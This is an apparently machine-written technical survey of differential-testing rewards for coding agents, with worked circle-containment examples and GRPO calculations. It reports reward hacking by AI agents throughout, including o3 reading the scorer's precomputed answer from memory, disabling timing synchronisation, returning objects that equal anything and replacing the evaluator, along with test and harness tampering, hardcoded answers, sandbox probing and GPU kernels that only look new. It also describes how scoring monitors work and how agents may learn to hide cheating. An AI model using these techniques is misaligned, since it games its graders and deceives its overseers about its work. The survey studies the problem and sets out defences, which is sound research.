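# Differential-testing rewards when the agent can edit or write the reference program

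## How a differential-testing reward works and what it assumes

A differential-testing reward scores a computer program by whether its outputs match those of a second program run on the same inputs. Developers use such scores to train and grade coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code with little human help. Training usually uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times, each attempt receives a score, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Because training reinforces whatever raises the score, a model can learn to earn a high reward without doing what the designers wanted to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

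The solution is the program the agent has to write. The reference program, which much of the literature calls a reference implementation, is the program whose outputs count as correct. An agreement reward is a reward that depends only on whether the two programs give equal outputs on the tested inputs.

### Why testers use a second program

The simplest way to test a program is to check its outputs against a list of known correct ones. For many tasks nobody has such a list, because working out the answers by hand would take too long or because people wrote the program to find answers they did not know. A test oracle is anything that decides whether an output is correct, and software testers call the lack of one the oracle problem. Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker proposed a workaround in 1981 for programs they called non-testable. Someone independently writes a second program from the same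 specification, and the tester runs both and compares their outputs. They called the second program a pseudo-oracle because it can be wrong too.

Differential testing means running two or more programs that should behave alike on the same inputs and looking for different outputs. The term comes from *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998), which describes work at the computer maker DIGITAL. McKeeman's group fed machine-generated C programs to several C compilers and kept the cases in which the results differed. Generated tests took almost no effort, so the group could run very many of them to find a few differences. A person then examined each difference, because two compilers can disagree and both be right where the C standard leaves a choice to the compiler writer. Most of the bugs were in the compilers DIGITAL used for comparison, not in its own.

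That routine discarded any test on which all the compilers agreed. Only differences were useful, and a person decided what each one meant. An agreement reward instead gives points for agreement and lowers the score for a difference, without anyone checking which program was at fault.

### The four parts, and one episode

An agreement reward has four parts: an input generator, the solution, the reference program and the comparison. The comparison is the code that checks whether two outputs count as equal. The reference program and the comparison make up the test oracle.

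In *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to translate C programs into Rust, a newer language that rules out many memory errors. They used the original C function as the reference program. Most C-to-Rust datasets lack tests that a machine can run, so they made their own.

1. A separate language model reads the C function and writes five test inputs.
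2. The harness, the software that runs the tests, executes the C function on the five inputs and stores the outputs.
3. The model in training writes a Rust translation.
4. The harness compiles the translation. If that fails, the reward is −1.
5. If it compiles, the harness runs it on the same five inputs and compares each output with the stored one. The reward is the fraction that match, so four matches give 0.8. A translation with no match at all gets −1.

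Luo and colleagues add a second score, from a model that rates the reasoning behind the translation, and weight the two. For each function, the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes the rewards for several translations, subtracts their average from each, and divides by their standard deviation. Training then makes translations that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

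The C function in this set-up runs before the translation exists, and scoring uses only its stored outputs. Other systems run both programs on each input. *Guided Debugging of Auto-Translated Code Using Differential Testing* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this to find the faulty lines in translated code. The difference matters for security because an agent could tamper with the stored outputs in the first design and the live program in the second.

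Five inputs are few, and a comparison can find only the differences that its inputs trigger. McKeeman observed that random strings rarely get past a compiler's first checks, so his group built seven levels of test, from random characters up to complete programs that obey the C standard and print their results. Wu and colleagues use a fuzzer, a tool that repeatedly mutates example inputs, and stop it when the inputs have exercised 90% of the translated code's lines or a minute has passed. More recently, *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) trains a verifier model to find inputs, rewarding it for valid ones on which candidate programs behave differently.

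The comparison also has to tolerate harmless differences such as rounding, or it will mark correct solutions as wrong, but too much tolerance lets real errors through. McKeeman's group printed only a few significant digits of decimal numbers so that rounding would not show up as a difference.

### The two forms of the reward

Write *f* for the reference program, *g* for the solution and *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ for the tested inputs. Let eq(*a*, *b*) be 1 if the comparison accepts *a* and *b* as equal and 0 if it does not. The pass-rate reward is the share of inputs on which the outputs agree:

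R_rate = [eq(*g*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₁)) + … + eq(*g*(*x*ₙ), *f*(*x*ₙ))] / *n*

The all-or-nothing reward keeps only the perfect score:

R_all = 1 if R_rate = 1, and 0 otherwise

The translation reward above is a pass-rate reward with penalties at the bottom end. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for coding agents, uses the all-or-nothing rule with a reference function that the agent never sees. In the main runs, the agent starts with ten input-output pairs from this Python function. It can request the function's output on inputs it chooses, within a limit of 30 pairs, and then writes a program that should behave the same way. Two differential-testing tools search for an input on which the program and the function differ. If they find one, the agent receives it as a counterexample and can revise its program. The agent may call this check twice. The task counts as solved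 only if the tools find no difference.

Wei and colleagues use the rule to grade agents, not to train them, but the same 0 or 1 could serve as a training reward. They note that no procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. A pass therefore means that a limited search found no difference.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, when every attempt at a hard task fails, all the attempts score 0 and GRPO gets no learning signal. The pass-rate form gives partial credit in such cases. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested whether this helps. They used unit tests (small checks of a program's behaviour), but their two reward formulas have the same structure as those above. Across three base models, the pass-rate form brought no reliable gain. One model, Qwen3-4B, solved 46.4% of the held-out problems at the first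 attempt after all-or-nothing training and 44.2% after pass-rate training. For another, the figures were 40.6% and 40.9%. Li and colleagues explain that the pass rate is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct, because a shortcut can pass most tests while a program that needs one small repair may fail many.

### An example: do three points fit inside a circle?

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes three points and a radius and returns "yes" if a circle of that radius can contain all three points. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that encloses the points and compare its radius with the one given. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that many programs written by coding agents mistakenly used the circumcircle instead, which is the circle that passes through all three points.

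Suppose the points are (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1) and the radius is 6. The first two points are 10 apart, so any circle that contains both has a radius of at least 5. The circle of radius 5 around (5,0) contains all three points, since (5,1) is 1 away from its centre. The smallest enclosing circle therefore has radius 5, which is less than 6, so the correct answer is yes.

The centre of the circumcircle is equidistant from (0,0) and (10,0), so its coordinates are (5, *k*). Its squared distance is 25 + *k*² to (0,0) and (1 − *k*)² to (5,1). Setting these equal gives *k* = −12 and a radius of √(25 + 144) = 13. Since 13 is more than 6, the faulty program returns "no".

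The mistake does not show on every input. The two circles are the same whenever no angle of the triangle exceeds 90 degrees, and even for this very flat triangle the two programs differ only if the radius is at least 5 and less than 13. A set of five inputs might look like this:

| Points | Radius | Correct program | Circumcircle program |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (10,0), (5,1) | 6 | yes | no |
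| (0,0), (10,0), (5,1) | 4 | no | no |
| (0,0), (10,0), (5,1) | 14 | yes | yes |
| (0,0), (6,0), (3,4) | 4 | yes | yes |
| (0,0), (6,0), (3,4) | 3 | no | no |

Either program can be the solution, and either can be the reference. On these five inputs the rewards are:

| | Correct reference | Reference with the circumcircle error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | all-or-nothing 1, pass rate 1 | all-or-nothing 0, pass rate 0.8 |
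| Circumcircle solution | all-or-nothing 0, pass rate 0.8 | all-or-nothing 1, pass rate 1 |

A correct reference exposes the error, though the pass-rate form of the reward still gives the faulty solution 0.8. If the reference has the same error, the faulty solution gets full reward and the correct one gets less. Testing more inputs does not fix this, because two programs that both compute the circumcircle agree on all of them.

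When the reference program has an error, GRPO can train the model to make the same error. Suppose a model makes four attempts, two correct and two with the circumcircle error, and the reference has that error too. The all-or-nothing rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives −1 for the correct attempts and +1 for the faulty ones, so the update pushes the model towards the error. The pass-rate rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1. Their standard deviation is only 0.1, so dividing by it produces the same −1 and +1, and the push is just as strong.

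### The four assumptions

If an input has only one right answer and the two programs give different outputs, at least one program is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. If the outputs match, both may be right or both may be wrong. Treating a high reward as evidence of a correct solution requires four assumptions about the reference program.

A differential-testing reward assumes that the reference program stays as supplied. An agent that can overwrite the reference can make any solution match it. An agent that can change the stored outputs or the comparison can do the same.

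**The reference is correct.** What counts as correct depends on the purpose of the task. McKeeman described a company that replaces an old compiler and wants the new one to duplicate the old behaviour. The test then flags every result that differs, even if the new result is better. Translation from C to Rust is similar: if the aim is to preserve behaviour, the original is right by definition, bugs included. The circle function has a specification outside any program, so its reference can be wrong. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, lists this assumption along with a second, that the test ignores incidental behaviour. For example, a solution should not lose marks for listing items in a different order if the specification leaves the order open.

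**The reward assumes that the solution cannot use the reference program.** A solution that passes each input to the reference and returns its answer will match everywhere, even though the agent has written nothing of value. ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation, has to guard against this because the agent needs to run the original to learn what it does. The task instructions, as printed in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), forbid the agent to wrap the original, install it or look up its source code, and an automated judge marks violations as failures. In the formal description of this kind of task in *SpecFirst* (2026), a hidden test consists of a command line, an input and the output that the original produced, so a wrapper would pass every test and the outputs alone would not reveal it.

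**Its errors differ from the solution's.** This assumption matters only on inputs where the reference is wrong. If the solution errs differently there, the outputs differ and the problem at least becomes visible, unlike in the lower right cell of the circle table. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, rank references by how far one can rely on this assumption, with an independently developed reference first, a comparison among existing implementations second, and a consensus among programs from a single model last. They describe their ranking as a conceptual argument, and experiments are needed to show how often programs share errors in practice.

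### Who wrote the reference, and who can write to it

It is easy to run together the authorship of the reference and the permission to change it. Permission decides whether the reference can stay as supplied. Authorship bears on whether its errors differ from the solution's. The two vary separately, and each combination occurs in real work:

| | The agent cannot write to the reference | The agent can write to the reference |
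|---|---|---|
| **Someone else wrote it** | Inferring a hidden function, as in *CodeARC* | Porting or speeding up a program in a folder that also holds the original, when the harness runs that copy to compute the score |
| **The agent, or the same model, wrote it** | Training a model on agreement among programs that it has itself produced | Writing a slow, simple version and a fast version in one session and testing them against each other |

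*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) gives an example for the lower left cell. The model reads a programming problem and writes a set of test inputs for it, without the correct outputs. It then writes candidate programs, and the reward depends only on how their outputs on those inputs compare. Each candidate in effect serves as a reference for the others, since none is designated as the reference.

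File permissions protect only against the risks in the right-hand column, where the agent can edit the reference. If a harness locks a finished circle program that the same model wrote, the agent can no longer edit it, but the two programs will still agree if both make the same circumcircle error. In the upper right cell, the original reference may come from a programmer who made different mistakes from the model's, but that advantage lasts only until the agent changes the file.

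## Agents that change the reference or the comparison

An agent that ports or speeds up a program has to read the original, so this reference program is often in a folder that the agent can edit. If the harness uses that copy, or anything else in the folder, to compute the score, the agent can raise its reward by editing those files instead of improving its solution.

### Where a change takes effect

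An agreement reward depends on the reference's source code, any stored expected outputs, the process in which the programs run, and the comparison. Many Python harnesses load the solution and the reference into one process, so the two share memory. Python lets code in a process replace functions that other code there uses, which is called monkey-patching. A solution can use this to alter the reference or the comparison in memory without changing any files.

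Take the circle task again, with a correct reference and a solution that has the circumcircle error. The pass-rate reward is 0.8 and the all-or-nothing reward is 0. Each of these changes raises both to 1:

| Where the change takes effect | What the agent does | Trace it leaves in the files |
|---|---|---|
| The reference's source | Replaces the smallest-circle calculation with the circumcircle calculation | An edited program |
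| The stored expected outputs | Changes the answer for the first input from "yes" to "no" | An edited data file |
| The shared process | Has the solution swap the reference function for a copy of itself while the test runs | None in the reference |
| The comparison | Makes it accept every pair of outputs | An edited program, or none if the swap happens in memory |

The programs disagree only on the first input, the flat triangle with radius 6, where the reference returns "yes" and the solution returns "no". After the first of these edits, the reference also returns "no", so the harness counts five matches out of five. The unchanged solution still rejects three points that fit.

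An agent that changes a stored answer benefits only on that input, while editing the reference program's source also helps on inputs the harness generates later. If the agent makes the comparison accept every output, a solution that does no geometry gets full reward.

In training, the incentive to tamper is strongest on tasks the model cannot yet solve. Suppose four attempts at the circle task all contain the error and one of them also edits the reference. The all-or-nothing rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. GRPO gives the tampering attempt an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Without the edit, all four would have scored 0 and the model would have learned nothing from them. If the other three attempts had been correct, all four would have scored 1 and the tampering attempt would have received no advantage.

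That calculation assumes each attempt has its own copy of the folder. If attempts share a folder, one agent's edit can make another agent's correct solution fail. Similar interference does occur. *Avalon-M1* (2026) counts 24 faults in reinforcement-learning environments that involve agents competing for shared paths, counters and graders.

### Observed cases and rates

Well-documented early cases come from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Its 2025 *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described several runs by OpenAI's o3 model.

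One task asked for a fast GPU program, and the scorer compared its result with a correct one. Because o3's program ran in the scorer's Python process, it could search the memory for the answer that the scorer had already computed, and it returned that answer. It also switched off the synchronisation that the scorer needed to measure running time, so the program seemed to take almost no time. o3 left the reference intact and tampered only with the timing.

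In a second case, o3 tampered with the comparison. PyTorch, a Python library for numerical work, lets programmers define objects with their own rules for operators such as "==". The solution returned an object that counts as equal to anything, so the scorer's code still compared the two outputs, but the result was always true. In a third case, o3 replaced the function that evaluates programs with one that always reports success, then submitted a trivial program.

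METR found reward hacking of all kinds in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 did it in every run of one of those tasks. METR suggests the difference may be because agents on RE-Bench could read the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder and the agent software differed. The figures come from an early version of o3, which newer models have since replaced.

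A misunderstanding of the task does not explain all of these cases. In one case, o3 planned to return the scorer's own answer. When METR showed o3 this plan and asked whether it followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. On one task, METR added instructions not to cheat, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. METR paid human testers for high scores and knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

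By 2026, developers were reporting rates from their own training data. The Qwen team at Alibaba, in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), reviewed records of its Qwen-Turbo model repairing faults in real software projects. Each record lists the commands, file edits and test runs in one attempt. Two of the seven behaviours in the team's taxonomy involve changes to whatever decides the score:

| | What the agent changes | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
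|---|---|---|---|
| Test-oracle tampering | Tests, test data, expected outputs, or marks that tell the test runner to skip a test | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | Settings of the test runner, versions of other software, time limits, retries, or the choice of tests | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| All attempts | | | 59.99% |

Attempts with either behaviour passed less often than average. The Qwen team had already closed several known loopholes, and it takes the lower pass rate as a sign that closing them reduced the benefit of exploiting them. Another possible explanation is that agents turn to the tests when they are stuck, so these attempts include more hard tasks. The table does not adjust for difficulty, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

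The categories also include behaviour that may be harmless. In the team's example of test-oracle tampering, an agent added a new file to a project's test folder to reproduce a bug, without changing any existing test. In its example of harness tampering, an agent planned to skip certain tests on versions of a software library that lack the tested feature, which can be legitimate. The percentages therefore measure how often agents touched the test oracle or the harness, and the share that did so to cheat is probably lower.

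Tampering rates vary widely even within one project. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, reports that agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases before the system's developers added defences. Some studies deliberately make tampering easy. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses a testbed in which the model can write to its evaluator, and cautions that production systems do not usually work this way.

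### Detecting tampering after the fact

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which the agent can edit the test files, and compares three ways of detecting abuse. The benchmark uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The agent gets ten minutes in a folder that contains the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test inputs with their expected outputs, and a script that runs the solution and compares the results. It can edit all of these files, so it can change both the expected outputs and the comparison. There is no live reference program. The researchers also held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents.

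In nine of the problems the tests themselves were at fault. Some accept only one answer where the problem statement allows several, and others contradict the statement. One problem asks for a pair of whole numbers, and for the input 1 any pair (*A*, 1) is correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). Gabor and colleagues call these problems ambiguous and report them separately:

| | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
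|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded answers to tests, 145 other problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Hardcoded answers to tests, 9 ambiguous problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| Modified a test file, 145 other problems | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted test files after passing, 145 other problems | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

No agent modified or deleted a test file on an ambiguous problem. Gemini made the only modification in the 462 runs behind the table. After a failed test, it rewrote part of the test script because it suspected a fault in how the script handled input and output, and it also removed the time limit. Its solution was correct under the original script. The five deletions came after the solutions had passed and look like routine cleanup of temporary files. So none of these three agents got a wrong solution to pass on this benchmark by editing the tests.

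The first detector flags any solution that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one. It flagged 14 solutions. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics that work only on some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. It missed three heuristic solutions by Claude Code because they passed every visible and hidden test.

The second detector flags any change to the test files. It caught Gemini's edit and all five deletions, but it does not distinguish changes meant to cheat from other changes. It also misses answers hardcoded into the solution, because those do not change the test files.

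The third detector was a language model that read the problem statement and the final solution and judged whether the solution was a hack. With GPT-5 as the judge, it produced one false alarm and no known misses on the unambiguous problems, and two of each on the ambiguous ones. Gabor and colleagues consider it the most effective of the three detectors. However, the judge never sees the test files, and they measured its accuracy only on the Codex and Claude Code runs, in which neither agent edited any test files. They therefore did not test whether it can detect tampering with the test oracle.

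### Telling tampering from a justified correction

An agent that finds a fault in a reference may be right. Suppose the supplied circle program has the circumcircle error and the agent's solution is correct. The agent corrects the reference, and its reward rises from 0.8 to 1 under the pass-rate rule. The dishonest edit described earlier also changed the reference to match the solution and raised the reward by the same amount. Neither the score nor a log that records only which file changed is enough to distinguish the two edits.

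Evidence from outside both programs can show whether an edit to the reference is correct. In the circle task, anyone can check that the three points fit, so changing the reference's answer from "yes" to "no" is wrong and changing it from "no" to "yes" is right. For a larger program, the evidence might be a sentence in the specification, a case someone has worked out by hand, or a trusted program from another source.

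It also helps to run the edited reference on inputs other than the disputed ones. A real correction should give right answers for other flat triangles too. An edit that copies the solution's mistake will give wrong answers for them, and an edit that only special-cases the tested input will leave their answers unchanged.

An agent's own account of what it did is weaker evidence. On some tasks o3 admitted that it had gone against the user's intention, but METR found other tasks on which it consistently claimed to have followed that intention. A report made before the edit is more useful, particularly if it names the input on which the reference fails, so that a reviewer can check the claim.

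An edit can be technically correct and still unauthorised. Gabor and colleagues compare their results with ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose designers deliberately make tests wrong and count any agent that passes them as a reward hacker. In many of the hacks it recorded, the agent had corrected a wrong test. This broke the agents' instructions not to modify the tests, but Gabor and colleagues say that without such instructions the corrections would arguably be desirable.

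Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, define tampering by whether a change breaks one of seven obligations, regardless of intent. One obligation is that a recorded result must match the result it is supposed to represent. To test whether models can apply this standard, they had a language model insert pairs of edits into real changes that agents had made to their own harnesses. The two edits in a pair are in the same place and seem to serve the same purpose, but only one breaks an obligation.

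Claude Opus 5 classified 90.4% of the edits correctly, against 49.6% for random guessing. When it had to find the bad edits itself, it caught 84.2% of them and also flagged 9.4% of the harmless ones. If tampering were rare, say 40 of every 1,000 edits, it would flag about 34 of those and 90 of the 960 harmless edits, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. A harness could use these flags to select edits for closer review, but if it rejected every flagged edit, it would throw out many justified ones.

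### Moving the scoring out of the agent's reach

A harness can avoid the question of motive by scoring only with files the agent cannot edit. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured how well this works and what drawbacks it has. Their agents carry out machine-learning projects that predict credit risk from tables, classify small photographs, or label sentences as positive or negative. Each project folder contains a training script, an evaluation script that reports the score, and a reference file, metrics_ref.py, that computes the score independently. The agent may edit all three.

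The score measures how well a trained model predicts held-out data, not whether two programs agree, but it has the same weakness because the code that determines it is in the agent's folder. Atinafu and Cohen looked for evaluator tampering, where the agent changes how the score is computed or reported, and leakage, where the training script reads the test data. They compared four sets of rules, which they call trust regimes, in three kinds of run. Scripted agents attempted both abuses, control agents changed nothing, and "natural" agents were only asked to improve the score.

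| Regime | Code that determines the score | Test data during training | Scripted tampering that succeeded | Scripted leakage that succeeded | Natural runs compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mutable | The agent's editable copy | Readable | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| evalhashlock | An untouched outside copy | Readable | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| train_deny | The agent's editable copy | Blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
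| full_locked | An untouched outside copy | Blocked | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted attacks ran 120 times under each regime for each of two language models, with the same results for both. In the fully editable regime, every attack succeeded. Each partial defence stopped one kind of abuse but did nothing to stop the other. The natural agents ran 240 times for each regime and model. They attempted evaluator tampering in half of their runs and never attempted leakage.

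No tampering succeeded when the outside copy computed the score. This follows from the design, since the harness replaces any score the agent reports with the one it computed. The result confirms that the mechanism works but does not show that the agents became less inclined to tamper.

Atinafu and Cohen's 50% figure combines two types of natural agent, naive_hf and instruction_hf, each run 120 times per regime and model. The rate is 0.5 for both models, although one is several times larger than the other. A simple explanation would be that one agent type edited the evaluator in every run and the other never did. Atinafu and Cohen give no breakdown by agent type, so this remains a guess. If it is right, the figure describes a difference between two set-ups and should not be read as a one-in-two chance that an agent tampers.

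There are other reasons not to apply the rate to current agents. The two models, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, were small and old by 2026. Any edit to the evaluation script also counts as an attempt, so a clumsy rewrite would count. Still, in the regimes with an editable evaluator, the edits often raised reported scores well above the true ones.

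The added running time depended on how much the agents did. In control runs, full locking increased the median running time by about 2%. In natural runs, the two regimes that scored with an outside copy took roughly 25% to 31% longer than the fully editable one. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the natural agents' extra rounds of evaluation, each of which required more trusted checks. A harness that scores only once, at the end of an attempt, might therefore add less time.

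### Defences in order of strength

The weakest of the common defences is to detect edits with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. The harness records the reference's hash before the agent starts and calculates it again before scoring. Any edit, even an added comment, will almost certainly change the hash, so the check shows that the file changed but not whether the change matters. It also does not undo the edit, and it misses changes made in memory. In METR's equality case, a hash of the scoring code would still have matched. The evalhashlock regime also records hashes, but its protection comes from the outside copy.

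Restoring files goes further because it removes the agent's edits before scoring. *LEGO-RL* withholds the tests until the agent has finished and reverses any changes it made at the test files' locations. *Maco-RL* (2026) similarly describes isolating protected test files and restoring them. However, this protects only the files chosen for restoration. If they include the reference and the expected outputs but not the test runner's settings, an agent can still configure the runner to skip the test that fails.

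The harness can keep its own reference, expected outputs and comparison code where the agent cannot write, and take only the solution from the agent's folder. It then doesn't need a complete list of files to restore, because it ignores everything else in that folder. If the agent has to read the reference, the harness can give it a second copy, and edits to that copy do not affect the score. But if the harness loads the solution into the same process as the trusted code, the solution can still replace functions in memory, as o3 did.

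The strongest of these defences runs the solution in a separate process or on a separate machine:

1. The harness sends an input to a sandbox, a closed-off environment that contains the solution but neither the reference nor the comparison.
2. The solution returns its output as plain data, such as text or numbers.
3. The harness runs the trusted reference on the same input elsewhere, or looks up an answer it stored before the agent started.
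4. The comparison receives the two pieces of data in a process that has never loaded the agent's code.

In this arrangement, an object whose equality check always returns true can't affect the result, because only its printed value reaches the comparison. The data format has to be simple. Loading data in Python's pickle format, for instance, can run code, which would let the agent run its own code in the trusted process. Separate processes also need enforced permissions, since two processes under the same user account can often write to each other's files.

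| Defence | Edit to the reference, stored outputs or comparison on disk | Change in the memory of the scoring process |
|---|---|---|
| Hash check | Detects it if the file is on the list | Misses it |
| Restoring files | Reverses it if the file is on the list | Misses it |
| Outside copy | Ignores it | Remains exposed if the solution runs in that process |
| Outside copy and separate process | Ignores it | Prevents it unless the agent escapes the sandbox |

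*Avalon-M1* reports that agents probed their sandboxes in 25 environments, including in 23 of 146 sessions in one that poses security puzzles. Agents tried to stop or trace the program that runs their commands, and some moved system libraries. Each of these attempts only ended the agent's own session, but a crash can still corrupt the reward. If the harness records a crash as a score of 0, training treats the run as a real failure. The harness should mark the run as broken and exclude it from training.

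Developers can also leave the loophole open and penalise agents that use it. The Qwen team added a monitor that scans each attempt for suspicious behaviour, mostly searches for an existing fix, and lowers the reward if it finds any. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed and triggered the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The same kind of monitor supplied the penalty and measured the result, so any cheating it could not detect would count as clean.

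METR had warned of this problem in 2025. It argued that penalties can teach a model to hide its cheating, and that developers would do better to repair the scoring code when they detect cheating. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) supports that advice. In 20 controlled training runs, repairing loopholes as they appeared reduced cumulative reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%. Repair also led to better results on held-out tasks than penalties based on the same detector.

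### A locked reference can still be wrong

Locking the reference also preserves its errors. These are common enough that developers track them. *Avalon-M1* lists 34 faults under misgrading and broken tasks, a category that includes wrong references and unsolvable tasks. The Qwen team describes a test that requires a message containing a spelling mistake, so an agent that spells the word correctly fails no matter how well the harness protects the test.

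In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined training data for an open coding agent, in which every program change had passed its tests. Rajan used differential testing to compare 873 of these changes with the fix that the dataset supplies as correct, and 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on a case that the task description mentions. Language models then reviewed the differences. In the first review, 60 changes were labeled wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. No person checked the labels.

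The 60 wrong changes were in the training data because they had passed tests that were too weak to catch them. Rajan also found that in 15 of the harmless differences, the agent's change followed the task description more closely than the supplied fix did. An agreement reward that used the supplied fix as its reference would have penalized the agent in those 15 cases.

Repairing a faulty test oracle can introduce new errors. Rajan had a language model write new tests to catch wrong changes, and 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the supplied fix. In a sample that Rajan re-checked, each failure came from a mistake in the new test, such as a wrong file path or an inverted expectation. Rajan recommends running every proposed test on the supplied fix and discarding any that fail. This removes many bad tests, but if the supplied fix is wrong, it would also discard tests that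 expose the fault.

Faulty expected outputs may also encourage reward hacking that locking cannot stop. In the EvilGenie runs, the three agents hardcoded answers in 9 of 27 attempts at ambiguous problems, compared with 4 of 435 attempts at the others. There were only nine ambiguous problems, so the exact rate is uncertain. The agents put those answers in their own solution files, which a harness cannot lock because the agents need to edit them to do the task.

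## Solutions that call or copy the reference

A solution can match the reference without editing it, by calling it or copying its code. When the agent's circle function passes each input to the reference and returns the result, the comparison computes eq(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*)). If the reference is deterministic, this equals 1 on every input, even if the answer is wrong. Locking the reference file against edits doesn't help, because the agent only needs to read or run it.

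### Copying in GPU kernel tasks

Some of the best-documented cases involve GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor and do the heavy arithmetic in AI systems. KernelBench, a benchmark for writing them, gives the model a reference program built from PyTorch operators, which are ready-made functions such as matrix multiplication. The model has to write a faster version. The harness runs both programs on random inputs, checks that the outputs agree within a tolerance, and computes the speedup by dividing the reference's running time by the solution's. A copy of the reference therefore has a speedup of about 1.

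The model needs the reference's source code because its task is to write a faster version, and the solution needs PyTorch to handle its data. Running the solution in its own sandbox is the strongest defence against tampering, but the solution can still copy the reference by calling the same PyTorch operators there.

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained an open model, QwQ-32B, to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's GPU programming language. In their early experiments with a smaller model, the model often copied the reference program, though they give no rates. One task supplied a program for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the model's solution simply called PyTorch's own ReLU.

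Another solution wrapped a faulty CUDA kernel in a Python "try" block and fell back to PyTorch's ReLU if the kernel raised an error. Such a fallback gives correct outputs whenever the kernel's failure raises an error. A third solution defined a CUDA version and then a second class of the same name that inherited everything from the reference. Python uses the later definition, so the CUDA version never ran.

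Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a GPU language embedded in Python. They list six types of hack, without frequencies:

- A baseline kernel calls the PyTorch operator directly.
- A ghost optimization puts the new kernel behind a condition that is never met, so the PyTorch operator always runs.
- A forgotten kernel appears in the file, but nothing calls it.
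- With an unused output, the new kernel runs and the program ignores its result.
- An identity kernel copies the PyTorch operator's output without changing it.
- A no-op kernel adds zeros to the data or multiplies it by ones.

The last five all include a new kernel that contributes nothing to the answer. Such kernels make sense when the reward requires a kernel to be present. AutoTriton, an earlier model, received no reward in training for code without the marker that declares a Triton kernel. *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the released model on KernelBench's single-operator tasks and still found hacks in about 10% of cases, including kernels that were never called.

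A solution can also receive the reference's answer by accident. Baronio and colleagues found that KernelBench ran the reference immediately before the solution, and that the solution's output could be assigned memory that still held the reference's answer. A kernel that computed only part of the output could therefore pass. They fixed this by running the solution first. In METR's o3 case, the model deliberately exploited the same order by searching memory for a precomputed answer.

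### What a copy earns when speed counts

A copy is no faster than the original, so it might seem that paying for speed would make copying pointless. But the three projects also paid for correctness, and their speed terms gave credit for merely keeping up with the baseline. Baronio and colleagues gave a correct kernel 0.3 plus its speedup. Liu and colleagues gave 1 plus the speedup, which they capped at 3. Tehrani and colleagues added 1 to the speedup, subtracted 1.8, and applied the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Without any check for copying, the formulas give:

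| | 0.3 + speedup | 1 + speedup | Logistic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect kernel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct new kernel, speedup 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.43 |
| Copy, speedup 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 0.55 |
| Correct new kernel, speedup 2 | 2.3 | 3 | 0.77 |

Under all three formulas, a copy gets a higher reward than a genuine kernel that runs at half the baseline's speed. Genuine kernels are often that slow. Before training, QwQ-32B made 16 series of eight attempts at each task, and its best kernel for each task still had an average speedup of 0.53, counting tasks without a correct kernel as 0.

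Tehrani and colleagues measured speedup against the original program compiled with TorchInductor, PyTorch's compiler, which usually makes it faster. A plain copy of the original would therefore tend to have a speedup below 1, but under their formula any correct program earns a reward of at least 0.31.

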